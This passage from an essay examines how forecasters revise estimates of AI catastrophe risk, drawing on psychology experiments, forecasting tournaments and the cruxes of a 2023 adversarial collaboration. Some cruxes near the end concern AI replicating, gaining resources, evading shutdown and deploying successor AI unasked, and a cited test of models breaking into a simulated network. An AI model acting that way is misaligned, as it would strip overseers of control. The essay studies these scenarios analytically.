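Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, and a crux then resolves. The table compares the correct new estimate with the results of two kinds of error. "Uniform conservatism" means moving half the correct distance in log odds, whatever the evidence. The last column uses the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their first experiment. On that curve, the perceived strength of a signal is 0.88 × *S*^0.76, where *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

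| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Correct estimate | Uniform conservatism | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.9% | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% | 22% |
| 20 | 69% | 33% | 46% |

Uniform conservatism and the fitted curve both predict that people will move too little after a dramatic event. After a minor event, uniform conservatism still predicts that they will move too little, but the fitted curve predicts that they will move too much. Many of the cruxes in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were minor by the participants' own figures. A finding of dangerous capabilities by METR would move Blake, the skeptic, from 0.20% to 0.22%, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. For Yael, the concerned expert, the ratio would be about 1.5. Both ratios are below the point at which the card players switched from overreacting to underreacting. The poker-chip results therefore don't justify assuming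 that forecasters like these will move too little.

If the fitted curve is right, overreactions to minor news could still add up over time. Ten independent reports, read one after another and each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, should move a forecaster from 10% to about 22%. Someone who overweighted each report as much as the card players did would reach 33%. But this assumes that people take in each report separately. When Augenblick and colleagues showed several cards at once, people reacted less than they did to a single card of the same overall strength.

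The curve also may not apply to AI risk at all, because it assumes people know whether the evidence should raise or lower their estimates. Participants in the 2023 study disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would make a catastrophe more or less likely, and some weren't sure what a METR finding would mean. When people are unsure of the direction, the same theory generally predicts underreaction, because they keep their estimates closer to where they started. They may also ignore very weak evidence altogether.

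The follow-up experiment with cards varied the starting probability but never set it below 25%, so it offers little guidance about a skeptic who starts at 0.1%. People in these experiments tend to give the starting probability too little weight, an error called base-rate neglect. This would pull a very low estimate upward and could offset some of the conservatism.

### Evidence that turns out to be false

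Belief perseverance is continuing to hold a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited, whereas conservatism is revising a belief too little in response to new evidence. In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to read pairs of suicide notes and pick the real one from each pair. Regardless of their answers, they told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right, and others only 10. The researchers then revealed that the scores were fake. Students who had received the high score still rated their own performance more highly than students who had received the low score rated theirs.

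Telling students about belief perseverance, as well as that their scores were fake, greatly weakened the effect. In a 1980 experiment by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross, people read invented case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Many kept believing in the link after learning that the cases were fictitious. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies of corrected misinformation and found that corrections usually worked, but that on average the original claim still had a small influence.

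A forecaster can overreact to a piece of evidence and then persevere in the belief it produced after the evidence is withdrawn. Suppose someone at 10% jumps to 30% when evaluators report that an AI system evaded shutdown, although the evidence justified only 25%. The evaluators then discover a fault in their test and withdraw the finding. If the forecaster has learned nothing else, they should return to 10%, and stopping at 20% would be perseverance.

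### Evidence that people don't want to accept

Biased assimilation happens when people judge evidence by whether it agrees with what they already believe. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that supported their view more convincing and criticized the other study's methods. After reading about both, students on each side said they held their original view more strongly.

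The first part of this result has held up better than the second. Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993 and again found that people preferred the study they agreed with. People also said their views had become more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after did not show the same polarization. In 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three large survey experiments, one on the death penalty, in which they randomly varied the evidence people saw. People on both sides generally moved toward the evidence, with little sign of a backlash.

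Doubting an unwelcome study can be reasonable. A person with good grounds for a belief should suspect a mistake in a study that contradicts it, just as a physicist would suspect one in a report of a perpetual motion machine. The doubt is biased if the person applies a different standard to studies they welcome. A skeptic about AI risk who expects to find a flaw in every alarming result, and none in any reassuring one, expects their estimate to fall, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

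### Are some groups more rigid than others?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both are equally rigid, or people at the extremes are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right…* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had defended each view. They listed 44 ways earlier studies had measured rigidity, and the only one they could all agree on was how far people move toward evidence.

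Their two studies covered 6,181 Americans. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read a short report of supporting research, and rated the statements again. For example, some read that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others read that state economies do better under Republican governors. Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% of participants moved toward the evidence, 11% to 35% didn't move, and 11% to 25% moved away from it.

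Politics made little difference to how far people moved their estimates. In the first study, liberals moved by an average of 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the averages were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme political views also moved slightly less, by about 1 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity. The researchers agreed on these numbers, but some saw modest support for the idea that conservatives are more rigid, while others thought the differences were too small to matter.

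About a quarter of the variation in movement was between individuals, so some people did tend to move more than others, but their politics did little to predict which ones. This is a reason not to assume someone is rigid because of the camp they belong to, though the study didn't cover AI. Bowes and colleagues also couldn't calculate how far people should have moved. They counted a larger change as less rigid, but in the first study the "evidence" was a single sentence naming a university, and an 18-point change in response could easily be too large.

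### How accurate forecasters revise

Forecasting tournaments can show which habits go with accuracy, even though nobody knows the correct probability on any given day. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 forecasters who answered questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. On average, the forecasters made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they revised. The researchers grouped them by whether they revised more or less often than the median forecaster, and by whether their revisions were larger or smaller than the median forecaster's. They then scored each group on other questions, using a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2.

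| Typical revisions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Frequent revisers were no more accurate than others at first, but improved as they took in news. People who made small revisions were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. The superforecasters, whom the researchers analyzed separately, made about five forecasts per question and moved their estimates by only 11 points at a time.

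Forecasters sometimes returned to a question and entered the same number again, and those who did so often tended to be slightly less accurate. This habit was distinct from revising in small steps, because people who often confirmed their old number made revisions of about the usual size when they did revise.

A test by Atanasov and colleagues suggests that forecasters generally revise slightly too little, even those who make small revisions. They recalculated everyone's forecasts as though each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate. Revisions 20% to 30% larger made them more accurate, but only by 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

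In a different test, however, the researchers compared forecasters' squared changes in probability with their fall in uncertainty, and found that the typical forecaster moved too much. Only those who made small revisions moved by about the right amount. Both results can be true, because a forecaster who goes from 25% to 45% and back to 30% has moved a lot but may still finish too close to 25% if the evidence justified 40%.

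The tournament assigned training at random, so its results provide some evidence about cause and effect. An hour of instruction on base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts made people's revisions about 12% smaller and improved their accuracy. The instructors never told them to make small revisions. The trained forecasters probably started from better estimates and had fewer large mistakes to correct.

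These habits may not carry over fully to AI risk. Half of the tournament's questions closed within 81 days, and forecasters could see their scores, but it will be decades before anyone can score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100. Much of the news in the tournament also arrived gradually. A forecaster used to this might react too slowly if one experiment settled an important question about AI.

A small revision therefore isn't evidence of bias by itself. Suppose a forecaster goes from 10% to 12% after an AI accident. That is the right revision if the accident was about 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If it was three times as likely, the forecaster should have gone to 25%. An experimenter using poker chips can calculate this ratio. People disagree about the ratio for an AI accident, but researchers can at least compare the forecaster's new estimate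 with the one they said beforehand they would give.

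## Do people revise as they predicted they would?

Checking whether forecasters revise as they predicted means comparing the update they predicted, the update they made, and the update Bayes's rule requires. Suppose three people each put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%. A serious accident with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise all their estimates to 25%.

| | Predicted estimate | New estimate | Correct estimate |
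|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12% | 12% | 25% |
| Ben | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| Cleo | 25% | 12% | 25% |

Ana revised her estimate exactly as she had predicted, but far too little. Ben predicted his revision badly but ended up with the right estimate. Cleo correctly predicted how much the accident should change her estimate, but then didn't revise it accordingly. The third figure can't be inferred from agreement between the other two, and a researcher who compared only predictions with revisions would rate Ana highest.

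After a real AI accident, researchers could judge a forecaster's revision only against the ratio that forecaster accepts, and by that standard Ana's revision was correct. In some other fields, researchers can estimate how strong the evidence is and compare all three quantities.

### Psychologists and replications

The closest test comes from psychology, where groups of laboratories sometimes repeat a published experiment with thousands of participants. McDiarmid's 2021 dissertation, *Pscyologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beleifs After Replication Evidence*, describes a study, also published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, in which psychologists read about three findings that other researchers were about to retest. One was that Americans are more likely than people in Hong Kong to expect a rich person to live farther north than a poor one. For each finding, the psychologists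 gave the probability that the effect was nontrivial, meaning larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Some of them also read the plan for the replication and predicted what they would think after each of six possible results. Twelve to eighteen months later, they read the real results and gave new probabilities, without a reminder of their old ones. The final analysis covered 1,096 psychologists, including a control group who had made no predictions.

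McDiarmid used Bayes' rule to calculate how far each person should revise their own starting opinion. He represented the opinion and the replication result as bell curves and combined them, giving more weight to the narrower curve. Suppose a psychologist's best guess was an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, with an 85% chance that it was more than trivial, and the replication found an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The probability of a nontrivial effect should then fall from 85% to 27%.

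| Average probability of a nontrivial effect | When it should have fallen | When it should have risen |
|---|---|---|
| Before the replication | 63% | 68% |
| Predicted | 31% | 70% |
| Actual | 28% | 80% |
| Required by Bayes's rule | 5% | 97% |

Where their confidence should have fallen, the psychologists predicted an average drop of 32 points and made one of 35, but the evidence warranted a drop of 58. Like Ana, they predicted their revisions accurately but revised too little.

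McDiarmid had expected people to revise their beliefs less than they predicted, because nobody has a reason to defend a belief against a hypothetical result. They revised more, especially when the result should have raised their confidence. In those cases they predicted an increase of two points, but their confidence rose by twelve. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021), a press release about the journal article, describes the psychologists as good at predicting how their beliefs would change, which is much more accurate for decreases in confidence than for increases.

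Some of the gap may come from how McDiarmid worked out the predictions. The real results fell between the hypothetical ones, so McDiarmid drew a straight line between the two nearest answers. Someone who said 40% for an effect of 0.05 and 80% for an effect of 0.20 would get a predicted 67% for an effect of 0.15. If asked directly, they might have said 75%, because 0.15 is past the cutoff of 0.1. Averages can also hide individual errors. If one psychologist moved 20 points more than predicted and another moved 20 points less, the average error would be zero.

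The Bayesian figures assume that a replication tests exactly the same effect as the original. A psychologist who thought that moving an experiment from paper to a computer screen had changed it would have good reason to revise less. This doesn't seem to explain the whole shortfall, though. Even when people gave a replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity to the original, their confidence fell only to 17% on average, when it should have fallen to 4%.

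Wanting a finding to be true made little difference. Among people who started out equally confident, each extra point on a five-point scale of personal investment was associated with a final estimate about two points higher. But probably few of these psychologists had worked on the findings they were judging, and they may have had little to lose by changing their minds.

### Experts who bet on their theories

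The political scientist Philip Tetlock found much more resistance among experts whose own theories were at stake. For *Expert Political Judgment*, a book based on almost 20 years of forecasts, Tetlock asked experts to make "reputational bets". They said how confident they were in their view of the forces at work in a country, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. The last two answers give a likelihood ratio, which commits the expert to a particular change in confidence once the outcome is known.

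Suppose an expert in 1985 is 80% confident that the Soviet system cannot reform itself. The expert gives major reforms within five years a 10% chance if that view is right and a 40% chance if a rival view is right. The reforms then happen. Because they were four times as likely under the rival view, the expert's odds should fall from 4:1 to 1:1, which lowers their confidence from 80% to 50%.

Tetlock placed the experts on a scale between "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ideas and distrust grand theories. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that after a surprising outcome, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%. In the Soviet example, a typical fox would drop from 80% to about 62%, and a typical hedgehog only to about 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident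 in a view that had just failed.

Some experts defended their failed predictions by saying they had been almost right, because the outcome they predicted had nearly happened. Hardly anyone made this excuse for a rival. Others said they were wrong only about the timing and the outcome would still happen, or that they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the side of caution. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for such mistakes, but the hedgehogs still did worse.

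In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls how American experts misjudged Mikhail Gorbachev. Liberals worried that President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back toward Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet afterward almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, said the United States had forced the Soviets to change.

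A defense can be true and still not excuse a small revision. Political events do run late, and a theory can survive a missed deadline. But an expert who thinks delays are common should allow for them beforehand, by lowering the probability that the outcome occurs within five years if the theory is right. The likelihood ratio will then be closer to 1, and a missed deadline will require a smaller revision. An expert who mentions delays only after the deadline has passed should still make the larger revision that the original probabilities imply.

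Tetlock's results don't directly contradict McDiarmid's, because McDiarmid's psychologists stated the new probability they expected to give, whereas Tetlock calculated it from the experts' other answers. People often combine probabilities badly, so an expert could revise by less than the calculated amount without realizing that this was inconsistent with their earlier answers. Collins also notes that few experts spontaneously considered how likely an outcome would be if their own view was wrong, which is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. Poor arithmetic probably accounts for some of the shortfall, but it wouldn't lead people to excuse their own near misses and not their rivals'.

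### Supposing something and learning it

Even people with nothing to defend may answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) compared the two in three experiments with Princeton students. In the first two, students briefly saw a deck of 20 cards, each showing a green or yellow square and a dog or a duck, and then drew a card face down. Some saw half of the card, such as a green square, while others only supposed that the square was green. Both groups estimated the chance that the other half showed a dog. Students who saw the square were off by an average of 9 percentage points in one experiment and 13 in the other, while those who only supposed it were off by 16 and 21.

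The third experiment concerned the 1992 presidential election, which the students knew only vaguely. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won a swing state, then estimated the chance that he had the same result in another. A second group made this estimate after only supposing the first result, and a third estimated the chance for the second state with no information about the first.

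| | Average probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 51% | 0.29 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |

The average estimate moved two points when students supposed a result and thirteen when they learned it. The learners weren't overreacting, since about 60% of the pairs of states did have matching results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people fail to imagine what it would be like to believe the supposed fact. To illustrate, they ask readers to picture lions roaming the neighborhood and say how likely other events would then seem. But each group had only 20 students, and no student both supposed and learned a result. Watching someone look up an election result may also have made the learners think harder about it.

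In *Contingent Belief Updating* (2024), Aina, Amelio and Brütt ran a larger test in which the correct answers were known exactly. Their 450 participants did a version of the poker-chip task, in which a computer drew a blue or orange ball from one of two bags. One group saw the ball's color before judging which bag it came from. A second group didn't see the ball and made the judgment supposing it was one particular color, such as blue. A third group did the same for both colors on one screen.

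| | Average error | Share of the correct movement in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the ball | 7.2 points | 76% |
| Imagined both colors | 9.6 points | 70% |
| Imagined one color | 11.2 points | 63% |

All three groups revised too little, and those who imagined a single color revised least. The difference between 76% and 70% could be chance. The errors of people who imagined one color grew over the ten rounds. Before collecting the data, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic experts to predict how accurate people would be when they answered for both colors, compared with when they saw the ball. Only one expected answering for both colors to make people less accurate.

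Imagining both colors helped only when blue was as strong a sign of one bag as orange was of the other. With evenly matched bags, such as 70% and 30% blue, people who imagined both colors did about as well as people who saw the ball. But if the bags are 95% and 30% blue, a blue ball is only about three times as likely to come from the bluer bag, while an orange ball is 14 times as likely to come from the other. With bags like these, people tended to treat the two colors as equally informative, and imagining both no longer helped.

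Most cruxes about AI are lopsided. A skeptic who gives a dangerous finding a 1% chance might multiply their estimate of catastrophe by ten if it happened but barely change it otherwise. The 2023 adversarial collaboration also asked forecasters only for their estimate if a crux happened and calculated their estimate if it didn't, which resembles the format that produced the largest errors in the experiment with bags. If AI forecasters make the same mistake, their expected updates are too small. The bag experiment can't show by how much, because its participants knew the exact contents of each bag, while AI forecasters have to judge the ratio for themselves.

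People can predict too small an update because they fail to imagine the evidence fully, and then update too little because they are defending a theory. These two errors can hide each other. Suppose an alarming test result ought to raise a forecaster's estimate by 15 points. The forecaster can't quite picture the result and predicts a rise of 6 points. The actual result is far more vivid than they imagined, but they find reasons to discount it and raise their estimate by only 6 points. The prediction matches the revision, so comparing them reveals neither error.

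### Theorists who agreed on a test

Scientists who design an experiment with their rivals commit themselves more publicly than people who answer a survey. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of consciousness researchers, published a test of two leading theories in *Nature*. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another, and locates it mainly toward the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex plays an important role in this. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and registered in advance what they predicted and how they would interpret the results.

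The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people looking at images. Integrated information theory's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized while an image was visible, but the researchers did not find this. The workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image disappeared, but it was mostly missing. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct. Neither side gave up its theory, and supporters of both argued that the failures were not decisive.

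That response could be reasonable. Suppose a theorist is 80% confident in a theory and thinks the predicted burst has a 90% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 50% chance if it is false. A missing burst should lower their confidence to 44%. If the burst has only a 60% chance of appearing when the theory is true, because so much depends on timing and equipment, their confidence should fall only to 76%. The registered predictions specified which results would count against each theory, but not how much confidence its supporters should lose, so an outsider can't tell whether a theorist who barely moved was keeping to the agreement.

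### Recording a commitment

A study of AI forecasters could fill that gap by having them write down a number beforehand. It couldn't rely on their memories, because many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Each forecaster would record their present estimate, both conditional forecasts, and how likely they think a "yes" is if a catastrophe eventually happens and if one doesn't. An independent organization would keep the dated answers.

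Forecasters should also say in advance which excuses for not revising their estimates they would accept. For a crux about AI evading shutdown by 2030, they could say what they would think if it happened in 2031, if it happened only in an artificial test, or if the system nearly succeeded. The list has to be short, because detailed scenarios can distort people's judgment. When Tetlock had experts split the question of Canada's possible breakup into many specific scenarios, their probabilities added up to 158% on average, and those of the foxes, the experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory, added up to 209%.

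A forecaster's recorded estimate may be out of date by the time the crux resolves. Suppose a forecaster at 10% predicts moving to 25% after a "yes", which implies a likelihood ratio of 3. By the day before the crux resolves, they have risen to 14%. If unrelated news caused the rise, the ratio still applies and a "yes" should move them to 33%. If they rose only because a "yes" had come to seem more likely, they have already made part of the predicted update and should stop at 25%. Researchers would therefore need to ask for estimates regularly, along with the reasons for any change, and ask again soon after the crux resolves. Forecasters should give the new estimate before seeing their earlier prediction, and then explain any difference.

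Asking people to predict an update could change how they later revise, perhaps because they want to seem consistent. McDiarmid included the control group for this reason, and a study of AI forecasters would need one too. It would also have to keep participants from dropping out between surveys. McDiarmid paid $10 for the first survey and $20 for the second, but 482 of the original 1,820 participants never accepted the invitation to return. In a study of AI risk, the people who drop out might be those whose forecasts have turned out badly.

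Some forecasters will say that no single event can test a view that rests on many connected judgments. *From Prediction to Learning*, an article about security experts' beliefs on Korea, proposes representing such views as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each belief affects the probability of the others. An AI forecaster's network might link dangerous capabilities to the chance that governments respond, and both to the risk of catastrophe. If METR found those capabilities but the forecaster's estimate of that risk stayed the same, researchers could ask which link had changed. If the forecaster now expected a much stronger government response, they would have to say so, and later events could test that claim too.

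## Have AI risk estimates moved as anticipated evidence has arrived?

The eight-week adversarial collaboration in 2023 happened to allow one comparison between predicted and actual revisions. Concerned participants mostly expected to learn little from cruxes about AI policy, but three of them lowered their estimates of AI catastrophe that spring and cited policy responses and public attention as the reason. Rosenberg and colleagues list this among their study's limitations and say the two facts "seem inconsistent".

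The inconsistency is smaller than it looks. The median concerned participant had a percent of maximum (POM) of 0.44% on whether the US government would adopt five of twelve suggested AI policies. A score that low can still reflect a shift of a few percentage points. Someone who put the risk at 25% and the chance of adoption at 36% would have about that score if they expected to fall to 21% after a "yes" and rise to 27% after a "no". Two of the three actual revisions were of similar size, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. The third, from 60% to 30%, was much larger than the typical policy answers implied. The participant who went from 21% to 18% also acknowledged leaving regulation out of their original reasoning, so part of that revision corrected an omission.

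The cruxes also described different events from the ones that happened. They were about laws, treaties and polls by 2030, whereas the news in spring 2023 was mostly that politicians and leading AI figures had begun to talk about the danger. The closest crux was whether at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2030 poll. The concerned group's median estimates of catastrophe risk were 25% if they did and 20.5% if they didn't, so the group associated greater public concern with higher risk. Participants may have imagined a public that was worried because AI had already done harm. The question did not distinguish this from concern that comes before any harm, which is more reassuring.

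Policy was also part of why one skeptic ended the study at 2%, down from 3%. They expected regulation to restrict open-source AI and slow the whole field. That slowdown has not happened, and open models have kept improving since then, with the best now only months behind the leading closed ones.

### The tournament's forecasts of AI progress

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved. Four concerned AI progress, and on all four, AI did better than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

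| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022, the superforecasters expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

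These results favor the experts' view of how fast AI was improving, but it is hard to say by how much. Each result alone was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The four results are not independent, because all of them followed from rapid improvement in language models, so the combined ratio is probably much nearer to four than to the 65 or so that multiplying the ratios would give.

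The experts' advantage did not extend to the other subjects. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much progress in climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

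Superforecasters could accept the experts' view of AI progress without accepting their view of the danger. In the tournament's follow-up survey, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at only 1% even if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Individual forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

The scoring exercise used the forecasts from 2022 and collected no new ones. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating on October 31, 2022. The Institute doesn't appear to have published a second round of extinction estimates from the whole group, so it is unclear whether the superforecasters who underestimated AI progress have become more worried. The skeptics' best crux in the 2023 study is what the tournament's superforecasters will say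 in a new survey in 2030. Other tournament questions also resolve that year, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A biological capability that arrived early

A study of biological risk comes closer to a real test, because its participants said how a particular AI capability would change their estimates, and AI soon reached it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory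 problems.

If their forecasts were coherent, the experts could have given AI at most a 20% chance of matching the virologists, since that result would multiply their risk estimate by five. Most didn't expect it until after 2030, which is consistent with that limit. OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives its score as 43.8%, against an average of 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialties.

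If the experts revised as they had predicted, their median should have risen to about 1.5%. No published survey seems to have asked the same 68 people again, but later in 2025 the Institute put a very similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was 0.3%. The first panel's median was also 0.3% before it was asked to suppose that AI had passed the virology test. AI had actually passed the test months before the second survey. The new question was also slightly broader, since an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage would count even if it killed fewer people.

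One possible reason for the gap is that the second panel contained different people. The first panel might have moved its estimate to 1.5%, although its generalist forecasters and experts had given similar answers, so the mix of the two groups probably doesn't explain the gap. Respondents may also have expected better safeguards. In a related scenario, where AI let half of non-experts produce influenza virus, the first panel's median expert lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies and DNA suppliers adopted strong protections. Some of the second panel may not have known about o3's score.

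The test may also have been a weaker sign of danger than the first panel assumed. When experts supposed that AI had matched top virologists, they may have pictured a system that could guide an amateur through real laboratory work. A trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, suggests that an AI can match experts on a test without being able to do this. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

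This trial was the reason for the second panel. Before the results were in, the median respondent expected 27% of the novices with language models to succeed and 12% of those without. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the results and gave new estimates of the risk. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

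Research on AI risk rarely captures the same people revising their estimates after a known piece of evidence, as these respondents did. Most of those who changed their estimates moved them in the direction the evidence supported. But respondents also saw one another's forecasts, and three months of other news had passed, so the trial may not account for all of the change. The 15 people who had best predicted the results had less to learn from them, yet their median estimate still fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, which suggests that surprise at the results was not the only cause.

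Active Site had wanted respondents to state in advance how their estimates would depend on the results. Parry and colleagues report medians and counts, which can't show whether each person's estimate moved as far as they had predicted. They also asked respondents how a 2026 repeat of the trial would affect their estimates. The median respondent would put the risk at 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with newer models and 5% without them. Respondents thought that result unlikely. After seeing the 2025 results, they expected about 7% of novices with language models to succeed in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

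### The same people or different people

Most evidence about changing opinions on AI comes from surveys that use a new sample each time. Suppose five experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 30%, for a median of 5%. If the two least worried don't answer the next survey and two newcomers answer 20% and 25%, the median rises to 20% even though nobody has changed their mind.

Estimates from surveys of AI researchers can also shift because different people took part. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey published in 2018 gave 2061 as the median date for artificial general intelligence, while one from 2023 gave 2047. The review leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing the technology 15 to 25 years away. That habit would fit the 2023 estimate, which was 24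 years away, but not the earlier one, which was 43. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of forecasters and finds that every group shortened its estimates in recent years. A change in who took part is less likely to explain a shift across all five groups than a shift between two surveys.

Shorter timelines don't necessarily lead to higher estimates of catastrophe. A forecaster might expect powerful AI ten years sooner than before but also think governments are taking AI more seriously.

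*Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project set up to follow opinions more closely by repeatedly surveying AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The answers use Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", on which credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters gave higher answers the second time.

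This is better evidence that people changed their views than two separate surveys would be, especially if the comparison covers only people who answered both times. But the scale measures the size of AI's effects, not whether they are good or bad, so an AI that cured most diseases would rank as high as one that caused a disaster.

The panel's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covers the chance of an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance that AI directly causes one. Panelists were also asked for forecasts under particular scenarios of AI progress. If the Institute repeats these questions, it can compare how people revise their forecasts with what they predicted for the scenario closest to what happened. Comparing the panel's answers with the 2022 tournament's estimates for a similar event would again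 confuse changes of mind with differences in who took part.

### Five cruxes in December 2026

Most of the 2023 cruxes have until 2030 to resolve, but participants forecast them more than three years ago. The table shows the median chance each camp gave to five of the cruxes and each one's current status.

| Crux | Concerned | Skeptics | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Has happened |
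| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Open |
| AI writes and deploys better AI without being asked | 10% | 2% | Open |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | Open, with bills proposed |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% | Open, and looks less likely |

The mathematics question was whether an AI system would be "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem, meaning that the key pieces of the solution were found by prompting the system. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem, in 88 hours. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem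 and a Millennium problem. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy decides the answer to the question, but a "no" seems very unlikely.

Such a result also surprised people other than the 2023 participants. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

Neither camp had expected the answer to change its estimate much. The skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no". The concerned group's was 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no", so if anything a solution would have reassured them. But a "yes" covered many possible events, including a mathematician getting one crucial idea from a chatbot in 2029. Participants might react more strongly to thousands of agents finding a proof in under four days, because that also shows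 how quickly AI's general abilities have grown.

The question about dangerous capabilities is still open because its requirements are demanding. METR or a similar project must conclude that leading models have all three abilities, based on real conditions or a close simulation, and can evade shutdown "in the wild". No evaluator appears to have reached that conclusion. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help. An AI trying to escape control might need that skill, but the network had no active defenders, and the test did not cover replication or resistance to shutdown.

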